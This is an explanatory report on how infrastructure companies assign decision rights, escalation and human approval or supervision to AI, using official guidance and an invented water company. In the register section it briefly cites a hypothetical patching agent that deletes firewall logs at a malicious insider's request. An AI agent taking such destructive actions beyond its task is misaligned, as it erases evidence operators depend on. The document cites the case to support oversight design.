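# Decision rights and escalation for AI in critical infrastructure

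## How AI is used in critical infrastructure and who is involved

Critical infrastructure means the services whose loss would quickly endanger people or halt an economy: electricity, water, transport, telecommunications and, increasingly, the cloud computing that the others run on. If a city's drinking-water network fails, for example, hospitals and fire crews are in trouble within hours.

Companies in these sectors have automated their equipment for decades, with float switches, timers and controllers that follow fixed rules. They have since added artificial intelligence (AI) that learns its behaviour from data. They use it mostly to forecast and advise, and in some places to operate equipment. Each company that uses AI must decide what the AI may do alone, who is responsible for each decision, when a decision must go to a person, and how people can stop the AI.

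### Basic terms

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, such as the controller that starts a pump when a reservoir runs low. A payroll server, by contrast, is information technology (IT). Because a fault in OT can flood a street or poison a water supply, engineers test changes to it more cautiously than changes to office software.

A decision right is the recognised authority to make a given decision. A named person, role, organisation or machine can hold it. At a water company, the shift supervisor might hold the right to shut a trunk main. Escalation means passing a decision or problem to someone with more authority, knowledge or time. For example, an operator watching the screens might see pressure falling for no obvious reason and ring the duty engineer. An AI escalates when it refers a decision to a person instead of acting.

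A person overrides an AI decision by replacing, reversing or stopping it, for example by restarting a pump that the AI has just switched off. A fallback is how the service runs when the AI is off, either by conventional automation or by hand. For that pump, it might be the old float switch in the reservoir. Overrides depend on fallbacks because whoever switches the AI off needs another way to keep the water moving.

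### The layers of an industrial network

Engineers commonly describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, a stack of levels from field devices at the bottom to business systems at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies, lists AI uses at each level, some established and others only potential.

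| Purdue level | What sits there | What AI does there |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Little itself; the devices produce the data that train predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers that regulate one process | Small pre-trained models spot anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control screens and the SCADA software (supervisory control and data acquisition) behind them | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the person on shift |
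| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, which are databases of past readings, and systems that coordinate a whole site | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend operating decisions |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and agents streamline business processes; other models search IT and OT data for threats |

A safe state, in the second row, is a condition the equipment can hold without causing harm while nobody decides.

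Suppose a sensor in a reservoir (Level 0) registers a falling water level, and the local controller (Level 1) starts a pump. A control-room screen (Level 2) shows the pump running, and a model there detects unusual vibration and raises an alert. A historian database (Level 3) stores the reading with years of earlier ones, and a second model estimates that the pump's bearing will last another month. On the business network (Levels 4 and 5), a language model drafts the work order. Of these five pieces of software, only the Level 1 controller operates the pump.

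The agencies say predictive models typically run at Levels 0 to 3 and language models at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the OT network. This keeps language models, which are less predictable, further from the machinery. But software at the higher levels can still be dangerous. For example, a maintenance agent on the business network that can book a pump out of service can affect the reservoir without sending a command to a controller.

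### Advice and action

Decision rights depend heavily on whether the AI advises or acts on equipment. Official definitions blur this distinction. The agencies' guidance applies the term "AI" to any system whose "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" influence real or virtual environments, so the term covers both a system that forecasts demand and one that closes a valve automatically.

Much of the control-room AI that power organisations describe in public is advisory. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning that gives grid staff recommendations at critical moments (*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, 2025). The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, offers a tool called aLLarMa that lets staff ask plain-English questions about alarms. EPRI (2026) lists the rapid ranking of critical alarms among the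 tool's benefits. On a night with hundreds of alarms, that ranking largely determines which ones a tired person reads.

AI that takes actions can do so under human approval or human supervision. Under human approval, often called "human in the loop", the AI waits for a person to agree before it acts. Under human supervision, often called "human on the loop", the AI acts while a person watches and can intervene. If that person is away from the desk, an AI that needs approval to start a pump must wait, while a supervised AI can start it anyway.

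The type of model also affects how well engineers can test it. A predictive model takes a fixed set of inputs, such as flow, pressure and time of day, and returns a number or a category. Engineers can run last year's data through it and count the mistakes. An agent built on a language model takes a goal in words, plans steps and uses other software to carry them out. The agencies point out that engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the same request can produce different responses. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of how an agent will behave later than it is for a predictive model. In *Control Room of the Future*, a presentation on eGridGPT, a language model for grid control rooms, Choi adds that an answer that is merely probable may violate the physical laws that govern the grid.

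Either kind of model can advise or act. A small predictive model inside a Level 1 controller may act many times an hour, while a sophisticated agent may only write summaries. A company that sorts its systems by how advanced they look will give the controller too little attention.

### How far adoption has gone

Official statistics are the broadest source on AI use, though they provide the least information about equipment. According to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, 20% of companies in the European Union used at least one AI technology in 2025. The share was 34% among electricity and utility companies, over 60% in information and communication (which groups telecom providers with software developers and digital platforms), and generally below 12% in transport and storage. Utilities appear to have adopted AI quickly, since Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in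 enterprises* gives 9% for electricity, gas and water supply in 2021, though the two groupings may not match exactly.

AI use follows a similar pattern in the United States. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of all businesses and 39.7% of those in the information sector used AI in early May 2026. It gives no separate figure for utilities. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, citing national census data, reports that transport lags in the United States too.

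None of these figures distinguishes AI that gives advice from AI that takes action. Since November 2025 the Census Bureau has asked whether a business uses AI "in any business function", so a water company that drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that lets a model run its pumps. Firm size also matters, because a large utility has more in common with other large firms than with the average business. Among US firms with at least 250 employees, 37% reported using AI.

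Supplier surveys cover industrial operations more directly, but the suppliers have a commercial interest in the results. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026) is based on a survey of about 1,000 operational leaders in 19 countries. According to RCR Wireless (2026), it found that 61% of industrial organisations run AI in live operations, while only 20% consider their deployments mature and fully scaled. It also found that 97% of respondents expected AI to increase their need for connectivity, and Cisco sells network equipment. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) covers only AI for OT security, which its sponsors sell. In that survey, 87.7% of respondents were using, testing or planning such AI, and 7.9% had deployed it for more than one function. In both surveys, the larger figure includes trials or early deployments, so the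 smaller one is a better guide to how many companies depend on AI today.

Named deployments of AI are easiest to find in the electricity sector. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* describes several in New York. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early. National Grid uses GridCARE to free up connection capacity for very large customers, and the New York Power Authority analyses drone data to manage vegetation near its lines. In all three cases, the AI informs people, who then decide. Public funding is also bringing AI closer to the control room. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is funding tools to manage grid operations and support staff in real time.

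Evidence that AI already acts on equipment is weaker. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that power grids, data centres and factories are moving AI into the control loop, the cycle in which a controller reads a sensor, compares the reading with a target and adjusts the equipment. Lee adds that some companies are exploring agents in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. Lee runs Dragos, which sells OT security, and does not say how many sites are involved. *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), from the American Security Project, a think tank, makes the broader claim that agents are managing complex tasks in nearly every critical sector, including transport and telecommunications. The claim is hard to use because "managing complex tasks" could mean rerouting trains or sorting emails.

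Regulators also lack information about how utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file an inventory of every AI use, along with their AI policies, within 60 days. The order suggests that the commission did not already have such an inventory. Utilities may struggle to compile one because most could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why, according to an expert who spoke to Wilden (2026) for *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*.

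On this evidence, advisory AI is common among large power companies. Autonomous control is also in use, but no count of it is available. Transport as a whole is well behind in adopting AI. The figures for water and telecoms are combined with those for other industries, so they can't support a firm estimate.

### The parties

The infrastructure company runs the service and deploys the AI. Industry documents often call the company the "operator", which is easily confused with the control-room operator, the person on shift who watches and controls the equipment. That person's job was getting harder before AI arrived. The American Public Power Association quotes a 2024 white paper in which NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes real-time work as demanding increasing attention, vigilance and abstract reasoning. This strain is one reason companies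 look to AI, but it also means that the person they expect to catch the AI's mistakes may have little attention to spare.

A supplier provides the AI model, the product containing it, or its installation. These may be three different firms, and the infrastructure company may have a contract with only one of them. Lee asks what a company would do if its supplier failed and an AI application became unavailable overnight. This question is far less pressing for a conventional pump controller that has already been bought and installed.

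The regulator sets conditions on the service and can demand information, as New York's regulator has. Emergency services depend on the infrastructure and also respond when it breaks. A fire crew, for example, needs pressure at the hydrant, and someone has to tell the crew if there is none. The public pays for the service and is affected when it fails, usually without knowing that an AI was involved. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) compares the stakes across sectors. A failed model at a bank might send a customer a needless fraud alert, while a failed AI-enabled control system at a utility might leave homes without power or water.

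### Many decisions and few people

Colleagues can ask a human dispatcher about any of the limited number of decisions made in a shift, but an AI that runs many sites makes more decisions than anyone can read. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving people fewer opportunities to step in or reverse course.

A hypothetical water company has 120 sites, a mix of pumping stations, reservoirs and treatment works. Its AI makes 3,000 operating decisions a day, or 25 per site, and refers 4% of them to a person. Two reviewers are on shift at any hour, and each review takes six minutes.

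If the invented company wanted a person to check every decision, it would need 300 hours of review a day (3,000 decisions at 6 minutes each). Keeping two reviewers on duty around the clock provides only 48 hours, so the company would need 13 people on every shift, none with time for a proper break. Instead, it lets the AI act alone on 2,880 decisions and refers the other 120 to the reviewers. Those take 12 hours a day, a quarter of the time available, which two reviewers should be able to handle comfortably if the referrals arrive evenly.

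Errors that occur at many sites at once are harder to handle than isolated ones. If the AI gets one decision in a thousand wrong and the errors are independent, the invented company averages three errors a day across its network, or one at each site about every 40 days. Staff can deal with these much as they deal with a sticking valve. But all 120 sites run the same model, so a bad software update, or a kind of weather missing from the training data, could make it wrong everywhere at once. Nine days with a simultaneous error at every site would produce 1,080 wrong decisions, close to the 1,095 that independent errors would produce in a year, so the yearly error rate would look almost the same in both cases.

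The 4% referral rate might not help on such a day either. If the model is wrong and its output shows no uncertainty, it may refer none of the 120 decisions, and the reviewers would learn of the problem from falling pressure or customers' calls. The two of them would then need six hours to check a single decision at each site, and the AI would make another 750 decisions in that time unless someone stopped it.

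## List the decisions and choose which the AI may take alone

The invented water company lets its AI make 2,880 decisions a day alone. To choose which ones, it needs a decision register, a table with one row for each kind of action the AI could take. Each row records the action, the worst credible harm, whether people can reverse it, how long before harm occurs, how long a person needs to intervene, and who makes the decision now.

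### Building the register

Each row of the register should describe an action, such as starting a pump, because one software product can take both harmless and dangerous actions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies, describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write to files across the whole system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs. A register based on the product's purpose would have listed only installing patches. The company should therefore start from the commands the AI's account can send.

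Actions that affect equipment indirectly, such as ranking alarms or booking a pump out of service, also need rows. CISA and its co-authors recommend an inventory of AI components and any other components that rely on them, which is a good way to find such actions.

The company needs to split a row when one of its columns has two different answers. For example, stopping a pump is harmless for hours if a full reservoir supplies the area, but if the pump feeds homes directly, their pressure drops at once, so each case needs its own row. The company can group sites with similar layouts instead of writing 120 versions of every row.

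The harm column should list the worst credible outcome, even if it is rare. At 3,000 decisions a day, an error with a one-in-a-million chance per decision would occur about once every 11 months. The company should also consider the harm if the AI made the same mistake at every site at once.

Reversibility refers to an action's effects, which can outlast the command. A control-room operator can reset a chlorine dose in seconds but can't recall water that has already reached people's taps. The last column lists who or what currently holds the decision, which may be a person or a conventional controller. If nobody can say who holds a decision today, the company should settle that before giving the decision to an AI.

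*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from the MIT research centre CISR, offers a quicker way to sort decisions. It draws on interviews with 27 executives at nine companies and places decisions in a matrix by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how unclear the right answer is from the data, and risk is how serious the consequences of a wrong answer would be. The briefing's examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecoms company with more than 50 AI agents.

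| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Example at One NZ | Recommended approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Selecting customers for a marketing campaign | Automate, with a person watching for patterns |
| Consequential | Low | High | Upgrading a customer's plan | Automate within set limits, with people handling exceptions |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Drafting campaign ideas | Let staff experiment with AI |
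| Strategic | High | High | Balancing demand and capacity in the network | People decide, with AI analysis |

The matrix is useful for a first pass through a long list of decisions. Its main weakness for infrastructure is that it leaves out how long a person has to decide. Two decisions can be equally clear-cut and risky, yet a person may have a day to consider one and ten seconds for the other.

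### The time test

Human approval doesn't protect against harm that would happen before the person could act, however skilled they are.

The nuclear industry has a well-developed version of this test. A plant's safety analysis sometimes "credits" an operator action, meaning that it counts on someone in the control room to do something in time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out how its staff should judge such claims in the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016). The plant's owner must show that the time available is greater than the time required, that operators can perform the action correctly and reliably within it, and that there is an adequate margin for uncertainty. As a formula:

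time available > time needed + margin

The time available comes from an analysis of how the plant would respond to the event. The time needed is the total time for diagnosis, communication, travel and many small steps, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure, checking a valve and starting a pump. The NRC expects the owner to assume the minimum permitted crew, to add the time it takes to call anyone else in, and to rely only on alarms and displays that would still work during the event. One acceptable margin is the longest time it would take to recover from any single credible operator error. If the gap between the time available and the time needed is small, for example under 30 minutes, NRC staff look more closely.

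Expert estimates of these times can be biased, so the NRC wants independent confirmation through methods such as walkthroughs and simulator trials. A separate NRC report on manual actions during fires calls for timed demonstrations in which staff carry out the actions as far as possible.

The American Nuclear Society (ANS) publishes the nuclear industry's standard on time requirements for manual actions, ANSI/ANS-58.8. According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, the 1994 edition provided a basis for deciding whether an operator could perform a safety action or it had to be automatic. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed 2024), covers how to identify, calculate, validate, track and document the time requirements. A water company should use the same method but measure its own times. Even within the nuclear industry,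 the NRC warned in 2016 that the standard's time intervals might not suit digital control rooms, because engineers had validated them on analogue controls.

A case in the NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) shows how companies get these times wrong. In 1996 the owner of the Salem Unit 2 reactor changed the emergency procedure for switching the source of cooling water after a leak. The new procedure assumed that operators had 11.3 minutes to complete the switch. NRC inspectors found too little evidence for this in the most demanding case, in which a valve fails to close automatically. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the crew trials had left it out. The owner's analysis had also ignored credible operator errors. A water company could make the same mistake if it timed human reviews of its AI only on ordinary days. It also needs to know how long a review takes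 when the AI is wrong and the screen is full of alarms.

The error at the Prairie Island plant concerned how much time operators would have to act. An emergency water intake could not deliver its design flow, so the owner planned for operators to shut off nonessential equipment after an earthquake. The owner allowed time for this by assuming that a canal not built to withstand earthquakes would remain usable for at least an hour after one. The NRC found that the plan relied on the canal and on operator actions that the plant's approved safety analysis had not evaluated, and took enforcement action.

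For AI, the company has to apply the test once for human approval and once for human supervision, because the time limit starts at a different moment in each, and an action can pass one test but fail the other. Under approval, the AI waits for a decision, so the company has to estimate how long the action can be delayed before the delay causes harm. Under supervision, the AI may already have done the wrong thing, so the company has to estimate how long people have to notice and reverse it.

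Failing the test rules out relying on a person, but it does not show that the AI should act alone. A conventional device, such as a pressure-relief valve, may work better, or the company may be able to change the plant so that people have more time. The NRC notice quotes earlier guidance that operator action "cannot be a substitute for automatic safety limit protection", and the same caution applies to an AI that is harder to test than a relief valve.

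### Five rows from an invented register

All the figures in this example are invented. In the company's control room, a person needs 2 minutes to notice a request or alarm, up to 6 minutes to finish another review, 6 minutes to do the new review and 1 minute to send a command, for a total of 15 minutes. The most time-consuming credible error is reviewing the wrong site. Repeating the review and the command would take another 7 minutes, so adding that as a margin brings the total to 22 minutes.

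| Action | Worst credible harm | Reversibility | Time available before harm | Time a person needs, with margin | Current holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule pumps | A reservoir runs low; homes and hydrants lose pressure | Good while water remains | 240 minutes | 22 minutes | Control-room operator |
| Change the chlorine dose at a treatment works | Poorly disinfected or over-chlorinated water reaches homes | Good for the dose, none for water already supplied | 20 minutes | 22 minutes | Treatment supervisor |
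| Partly close a trunk main on signs of a burst | Homes flood if the action is late; a hospital runs short if it is wrong | Good, within minutes | 10 minutes if late, 120 if wrong | 22 minutes | Shift supervisor |
| Book a pump out for maintenance | The remaining pump fails and the site has no spare | Good until the crew dismantles the pump | 1 day | 30 minutes | Maintenance planner |
| Return a treatment works to supply after a pollution alarm | Polluted water makes people ill | None | 240 minutes if late, 30 if wrong | 190 minutes | Duty water-quality scientist |

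The pump-scheduling figure assumes that the reservoir has 1,200 cubic metres of usable water when its low-level alarm sounds, and that customers draw 300 cubic metres an hour more than the pumps deliver. The usable water would therefore run out four hours after the alarm.

Chlorine dosing allows much less time. The works treats 1,200 cubic metres an hour, so water spends 30 minutes in a 600-cubic-metre tank after dosing. An analyser takes 10 minutes to confirm that the dose is wrong and sound an alarm, which gives a person 20 minutes to respond before the affected water leaves the works. A person needs 15 minutes, or 22 with the margin for one mistake, so chlorine dosing fails the test.

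The partial closure fails the test for approval, because a real burst would flood homes in 10 minutes. But if the AI closes the valve by mistake, the hospital can use its own tank for two hours, which gives a supervisor ample time to reopen the valve. Booking a pump out is easy to check, because the planner needs 15 minutes, or 30 if they check the wrong pump first, and the crew doesn't start work until the next day.

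For the final row, stored water can supply the area for four hours while the works is shut. Staff need 90 minutes to collect and test a sample and 10 minutes to decide. A spoiled sample adds another 90 minutes, for a total of 190. That fits within the four hours only if staff start promptly.

A row can pass the time test for one site but fail it for the whole network. In pump scheduling, for example, if the AI made a bad schedule at all 120 sites at once, the two reviewers could complete only 80 six-minute reviews in four hours. The other 40 reservoirs would run low before anyone reviewed their schedules.

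### Advice, approval, supervision and autonomy

The company has four main choices for each row: advice only, human approval, human supervision, and autonomy within operating limits. With advice only, the AI informs a person, who makes the decision and carries it out. With autonomy within operating limits, the AI acts without anyone watching each decision, but equipment that it can't change limits what it can do.

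Researchers have divided these options more finely. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced a ten-level scale, from a person doing everything to a computer that acts alone and ignores the person. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes four oversight modes for critical infrastructure. The two schemes correspond roughly as follows.

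| Choice | Sheridan and Verplank's levels | Sharma and Pursiainen's mode |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 2 to 4: the computer offers options, narrows them down or suggests one | No separate mode |
| Human approval | 5: the computer acts if the person approves | Human in the loop |
| Human supervision | 6 and 7: the computer allows a short time for a veto, or acts and then informs the person | Human on the loop |
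| Autonomy within operating limits | 8 to 10: the computer informs the person only on request, only if it chooses to, or never | Human out of the loop |

Level 6 needs particular care in a control room. The computer announces what it will do and goes ahead unless someone objects in time. An operator busy with another alarm may not respond, so an action that looks approved on paper may never have been reviewed.

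Sharma and Pursiainen would fully automate jobs that people are physically too slow to do, such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds, provided the design assures safety. They recommend human supervision for steady operation and human approval for high-consequence decisions such as restoring service. For crises, they recommend a mode called human in command, in which people set the goals, limits and escalation rules and the AI works only within them. Unlike the others, this mode concerns who writes the rules, and a company needs someone to write them whichever mode it picks for a given row.

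A single scale of automation can hide which parts of a task are automated. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and rated the automation of each stage separately. An AI that ranks alarms does most of the analysis, so it may do harm even though it carries nothing out. A supervisor who approves a chlorine dose may see only the readings the AI selected, in which case the approval adds little protection against a faulty sensor or a bad selection.

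EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses a simpler scale. Level 1 is assistance to a human, Level 2 is human-AI teaming and Level 3 is advanced automation. Its guidance sets objectives for Levels 1 and 2, so a system's level affects what the applicant must demonstrate. A proposed new issue of the guidance also covers Level 3, where the person may be remote or absent during the operation. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Three levels are easy to administer but too coarse for a register, because a company must know whether a command waits for a person or goes ahead without one.

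Some researchers object to autonomy scales altogether. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, review criticisms that such scales neglect loss of situational awareness, changes in context and misplaced trust. They trace much of the problem to the idea of a single loop that people are either inside or outside. That idea covers deciding and acting but leaves out most of the work of understanding the situation. A company can partly address this objection by recording, for each row, what information the reviewer can see that does not come from the AI.

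### What governments recommend

The two multinational guidance documents differ in scope and strictness. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners covers AI in OT, including predictive models. It tells companies to "Limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop". It cites safety and latency, since an AI system may be too slow for a process with strict timing. The agencies also advise caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. If the AI changes control logic, they suggest having a person intervene based on safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the system's state.

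The word "limit" allows some autonomous control. The agencies are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. For AI that only makes recommendations, they suggest passing its output through the company's existing process for approving changes. All of this advice is voluntary.

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners covers agents in IT environments, mainly those built on language models. Its wording on approval is stricter: "Prevent agents from autonomously executing high impact actions or outputs without prior human approval". Actions that need a checkpoint include resetting systems, sending data out of a network and deleting critical records. The agencies recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and they want people, not the agent, to decide when approval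 is necessary. They accept agreement among several agents for moderate-stakes actions but want a person's approval as well for high-stakes ones.

They go further in the introduction, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A July statement from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the call for human approval of high-impact or sensitive actions. The invented company's maintenance-booking agent clearly falls under this guidance. A small predictive model that schedules pumps falls under the December document, which gives the company more discretion.

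The EU's AI Act, by contrast, treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in managing water, gas, heating, electricity, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation of such systems. It does require a design that lets people oversee them, including, where relevant, built-in constraints that the system can't override.

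None of these documents includes a time test like the NRC's. A company could follow the May guidance exactly and require approval for a high-impact action, but the approval could still come too late.

### Whether to approve every consequential action

The case for requiring a person's approval is strongest when a mistake can't be undone. The person may know something the AI doesn't, for example from a phone call about a contractor digging beside a main. Approval also stops a wrong action before it starts, while supervision relies on someone reversing it. Sharma and Pursiainen add that AI tends to struggle in crises that differ from its training data, although they acknowledge that stress and information overload also impair people's judgement.

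Critics reply that human approval often becomes a formality. Santoro argues in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?* that late intervention is often too slow and inconsistent, and suffers from the same biases and gaps in information that the system was meant to fix. He would put the effort into design before deployment, and argues that if people rely on systematic cues to judge a situation, designers should build those cues into the model. Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include a person to satisfy a requirement, but whose design neither enables nor respects that person's judgement. They think human approval can work, but only if the company designs for it and can explain why it works.

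Approval can become a formality when reviewers have too many requests to handle. If the invented company required approval for every decision without hiring anyone, its two reviewers would have 58 seconds for each review, which needs six minutes. They could keep up only by approving most requests unread.

One NZ's experience partly supports the critics. According to MIT CISR, the company decided that clear limits let it automate some customer-service actions, and that having a person answer every question would slow the service without necessarily improving it. One of its firm rules is never to get a customer's price wrong. A telecoms company can correct that mistake with a refund, but some mistakes in critical infrastructure can't be undone, such as a water company making people ill.

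Santoro's alternative also has limits. His examples, a police dispatch system and a search for a suspicious van, are hypothetical, and he gives no measurements. Designers can build in only the cues they know beforehand. Manheim and Homewood similarly argue from control theory that engineers can set reliable limits for a system they understand and can measure, such as a fuel-injection pump, which runs too fast for people to oversee. If the context changes or the system can take an open-ended range of actions, engineers cannot design adequate limits in advance.

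This suggests that each side is right about different rows. A chlorine pump has a known range of safe doses, and a controller can enforce it faster than any reviewer could. An agent that reads emails and schedules work has no such range, so approval is a better safeguard for its important actions, if they are few and not urgent. Approval is worth having when the decision passes the time test, the reviewer has information that doesn't come from the AI, and the reviewer can realistically refuse. Testing is needed to find out how often reviewers catch errors under those conditions.

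### The choices for the five rows

The invented company lets the AI schedule pumps on its own within operating limits, because these decisions are frequent and easy to reverse, and approving each one would use up its reviewers' time. Two people could not rescue all 120 sites in four hours, so each reservoir keeps a float switch that starts a pump when the water level is low, whatever the AI has scheduled.

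For chlorine, the AI may adjust the dose within a narrow band that a separate controller enforces. Any dose outside the band needs the treatment supervisor's approval. That approval could take 22 minutes, but the water leaves the works in 20, so the company also installs a valve that automatically closes the outlet if the chlorine reading is unsafe. The area then runs on stored water for up to four hours, which gives the supervisor enough time to consider the decision. The company does not use a language model for any of this.

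The AI may partly close a trunk main under human supervision. A mechanical stop prevents the valve from closing far enough to drop the pressure below a safe minimum, and the shift supervisor keeps the right to shut the main completely. This is the hardest choice to reconcile with official advice, because it lets AI take a consequential action without prior approval. The company can defend it under the December guidance if it uses a simple, well-tested burst detector. Using a language-model agent would go against the May guidance. The company should also check whether a conventional pressure trigger would detect bursts equally well. If so, it doesn't need AI for this row.

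Booking a pump out for maintenance needs human approval. The agent may draft the booking, but its account can't confirm it. The planner checks the other pump's state in the control system rather than relying on the agent's summary.

The duty scientist decides whether to return a works to supply, and the AI only gives advice. Approval would also pass the time test, but the scientist would then be accepting or rejecting the AI's recommendation on a question where a wrong answer could make people ill. The AI forecasts how long the stored water will last, and the scientist decides from the test results. The AI's account has no permission to open the outlet valve.

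## Name who holds each decision and who answers for it

The fictional water company has chosen how much freedom its AI gets for each of five actions. It also has to name a person who answers for each action and make sure that person can change what the AI does.

### Matching decisions to knowledge

*Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) sets out an economic theory of where decisions belong in a company, based on how hard it is to pass knowledge between people. General knowledge, such as a price or a reservoir level, is easy to pass on, while specific knowledge, such as an operator's familiarity with an old pump that trips on cold restarts, is hard to pass on. If a decision depends on specific knowledge, it is often easier to give the decision to the person who has that knowledge than to explain everything to a manager.

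Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows beforehand which fact will matter. Suppose a hospital has drained its tank for cleaning on the day the AI closes a trunk main. In hindsight, a one-line message would have been enough, but to be sure of sending it, staff would have had to send hundreds of useless ones too. The AI has the same problem as a distant manager because it has only the information someone has connected it to.

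Giving a decision to someone else creates another cost, because that person has aims of their own. Jensen and Meckling recommend choosing the holder for whom the sum of the two costs is lowest:

total cost = cost of poor information + cost of conflicting aims

The company then needs a control system, which measures and rewards performance, to keep down the cost of conflicting aims. The table applies this to two decisions at the invented company, using invented figures. Each cell shows the combined cost, per occasion, of poor information and conflicting aims.

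| Who holds the decision | Stop the AI at one site tonight | Change the AI's operating limits |
|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator | $400 + $300 = $700 | $3,000 + $400 = $3,400 |
| Duty engineer | $900 + $150 = $1,050 | $600 + $200 = $800 |
| Operations manager | $2,500 + $100 = $2,600 | $2,000 + $100 = $2,100 |
| Supplier | $1,800 + $1,500 = $3,300 | $900 + $1,500 = $2,400 |

The control-room operator should be able to stop the AI, and engineering should set its limits. The supplier knows the model best, but its aims conflict most with the company's because a stopped AI makes its product look bad. The operator's $300 cost arises because operators are blamed for low reservoirs but not for high power bills, so they are tempted to stop the AI too readily. The company can reduce that cost by changing how it judges operators. The operator's lead over the duty engineer is fairly small, and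 giving the engineer the same live screens at home might put the engineer ahead. Jensen and Meckling point out that better information technology can favour either central or local decisions, depending on whose knowledge becomes easier to share.

Their theory is about self-interested people. An AI has no salary to protect, but it can still have the wrong aim. A scheduler trained only to minimise power costs may let reservoirs run low while electricity is expensive. A bonus won't fix that, so the company has to change the training objective or restrict what the AI can do. But fixed restrictions block good actions along with bad ones, and the narrow chlorine band will occasionally stop the AI from choosing the right dose.

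A company can also split a decision. Jensen and Meckling, drawing on earlier work by Fama and Jensen, separate the rights to propose and carry out an action from the rights to ratify and monitor it. Human approval splits a decision this way, since the AI drafts the maintenance booking and the planner ratifies it.

### RACI charts and their weaknesses

Many companies record these choices in a RACI chart, which lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. The responsible party does the work, and the accountable person answers for the result. People with relevant knowledge are consulted before the decision, and others are informed afterwards. An AI can be responsible in the sense of doing the work, but not accountable, because it can't explain itself to a regulator or lose its job.

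The invented company's chart has an extra column for who can stop the action without asking anyone.

| Action | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed | Can stop it without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule pumps | AI | Head of network operations | Duty engineer, on changes to the limits | Control-room operator | Control-room operator |
| Adjust chlorine within the band | AI | Head of treatment | Duty water-quality scientist, on changes to the band | Treatment supervisor | Treatment supervisor or control-room operator |
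| Partly close a trunk main | AI | Head of network operations | Nobody, for lack of time | Shift supervisor and the hospital | Shift supervisor or control-room operator |
| Book a pump out for maintenance | Maintenance planner, from the AI's draft | Maintenance planner | Control-room operator | Repair crew | Control-room operator |
| Return a treatment works to supply | Treatment supervisor | Duty water-quality scientist | Shift supervisor | Control-room operator | Treatment supervisor or control-room operator |

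RACI charts often fail because they name several accountable people. If operations, engineering and the supplier all answer for the pump schedule, each can reasonably assume another is checking it. For facilities under the US Department of Energy, DOE (1993) requires one individual who is responsible for operational control and has authority to make changes. One NZ applies a similar rule to AI. According to MIT CISR, the company deploys no agent without a named business owner accountable for its outcomes. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciled accounts, while a finance specialist in the AI team looked after it day to day.

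A chart can also make someone accountable without giving them the power to act. The US Geological Survey (USGS) tries to prevent this with a delegation policy that requires authority "commensurate with responsibility". The risk is especially high for shift staff who work with AI. The invented company's two reviewers can read only a fraction of the AI's decisions, so it would be unreasonable to hold them accountable for every one. The head of network operations, who allowed the AI to schedule pumps and approved its limits, should answer for the schedule. The control-room operator answers for their response to alarms, which should have its own row in the full chart.

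### Authority to act without permission

The extra column in the chart reflects a lesson the power industry learned from the blackout of 14 August 2003, which spread from northern Ohio across eight US states and Ontario. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006), the blackout affected an estimated 50 million people and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion.

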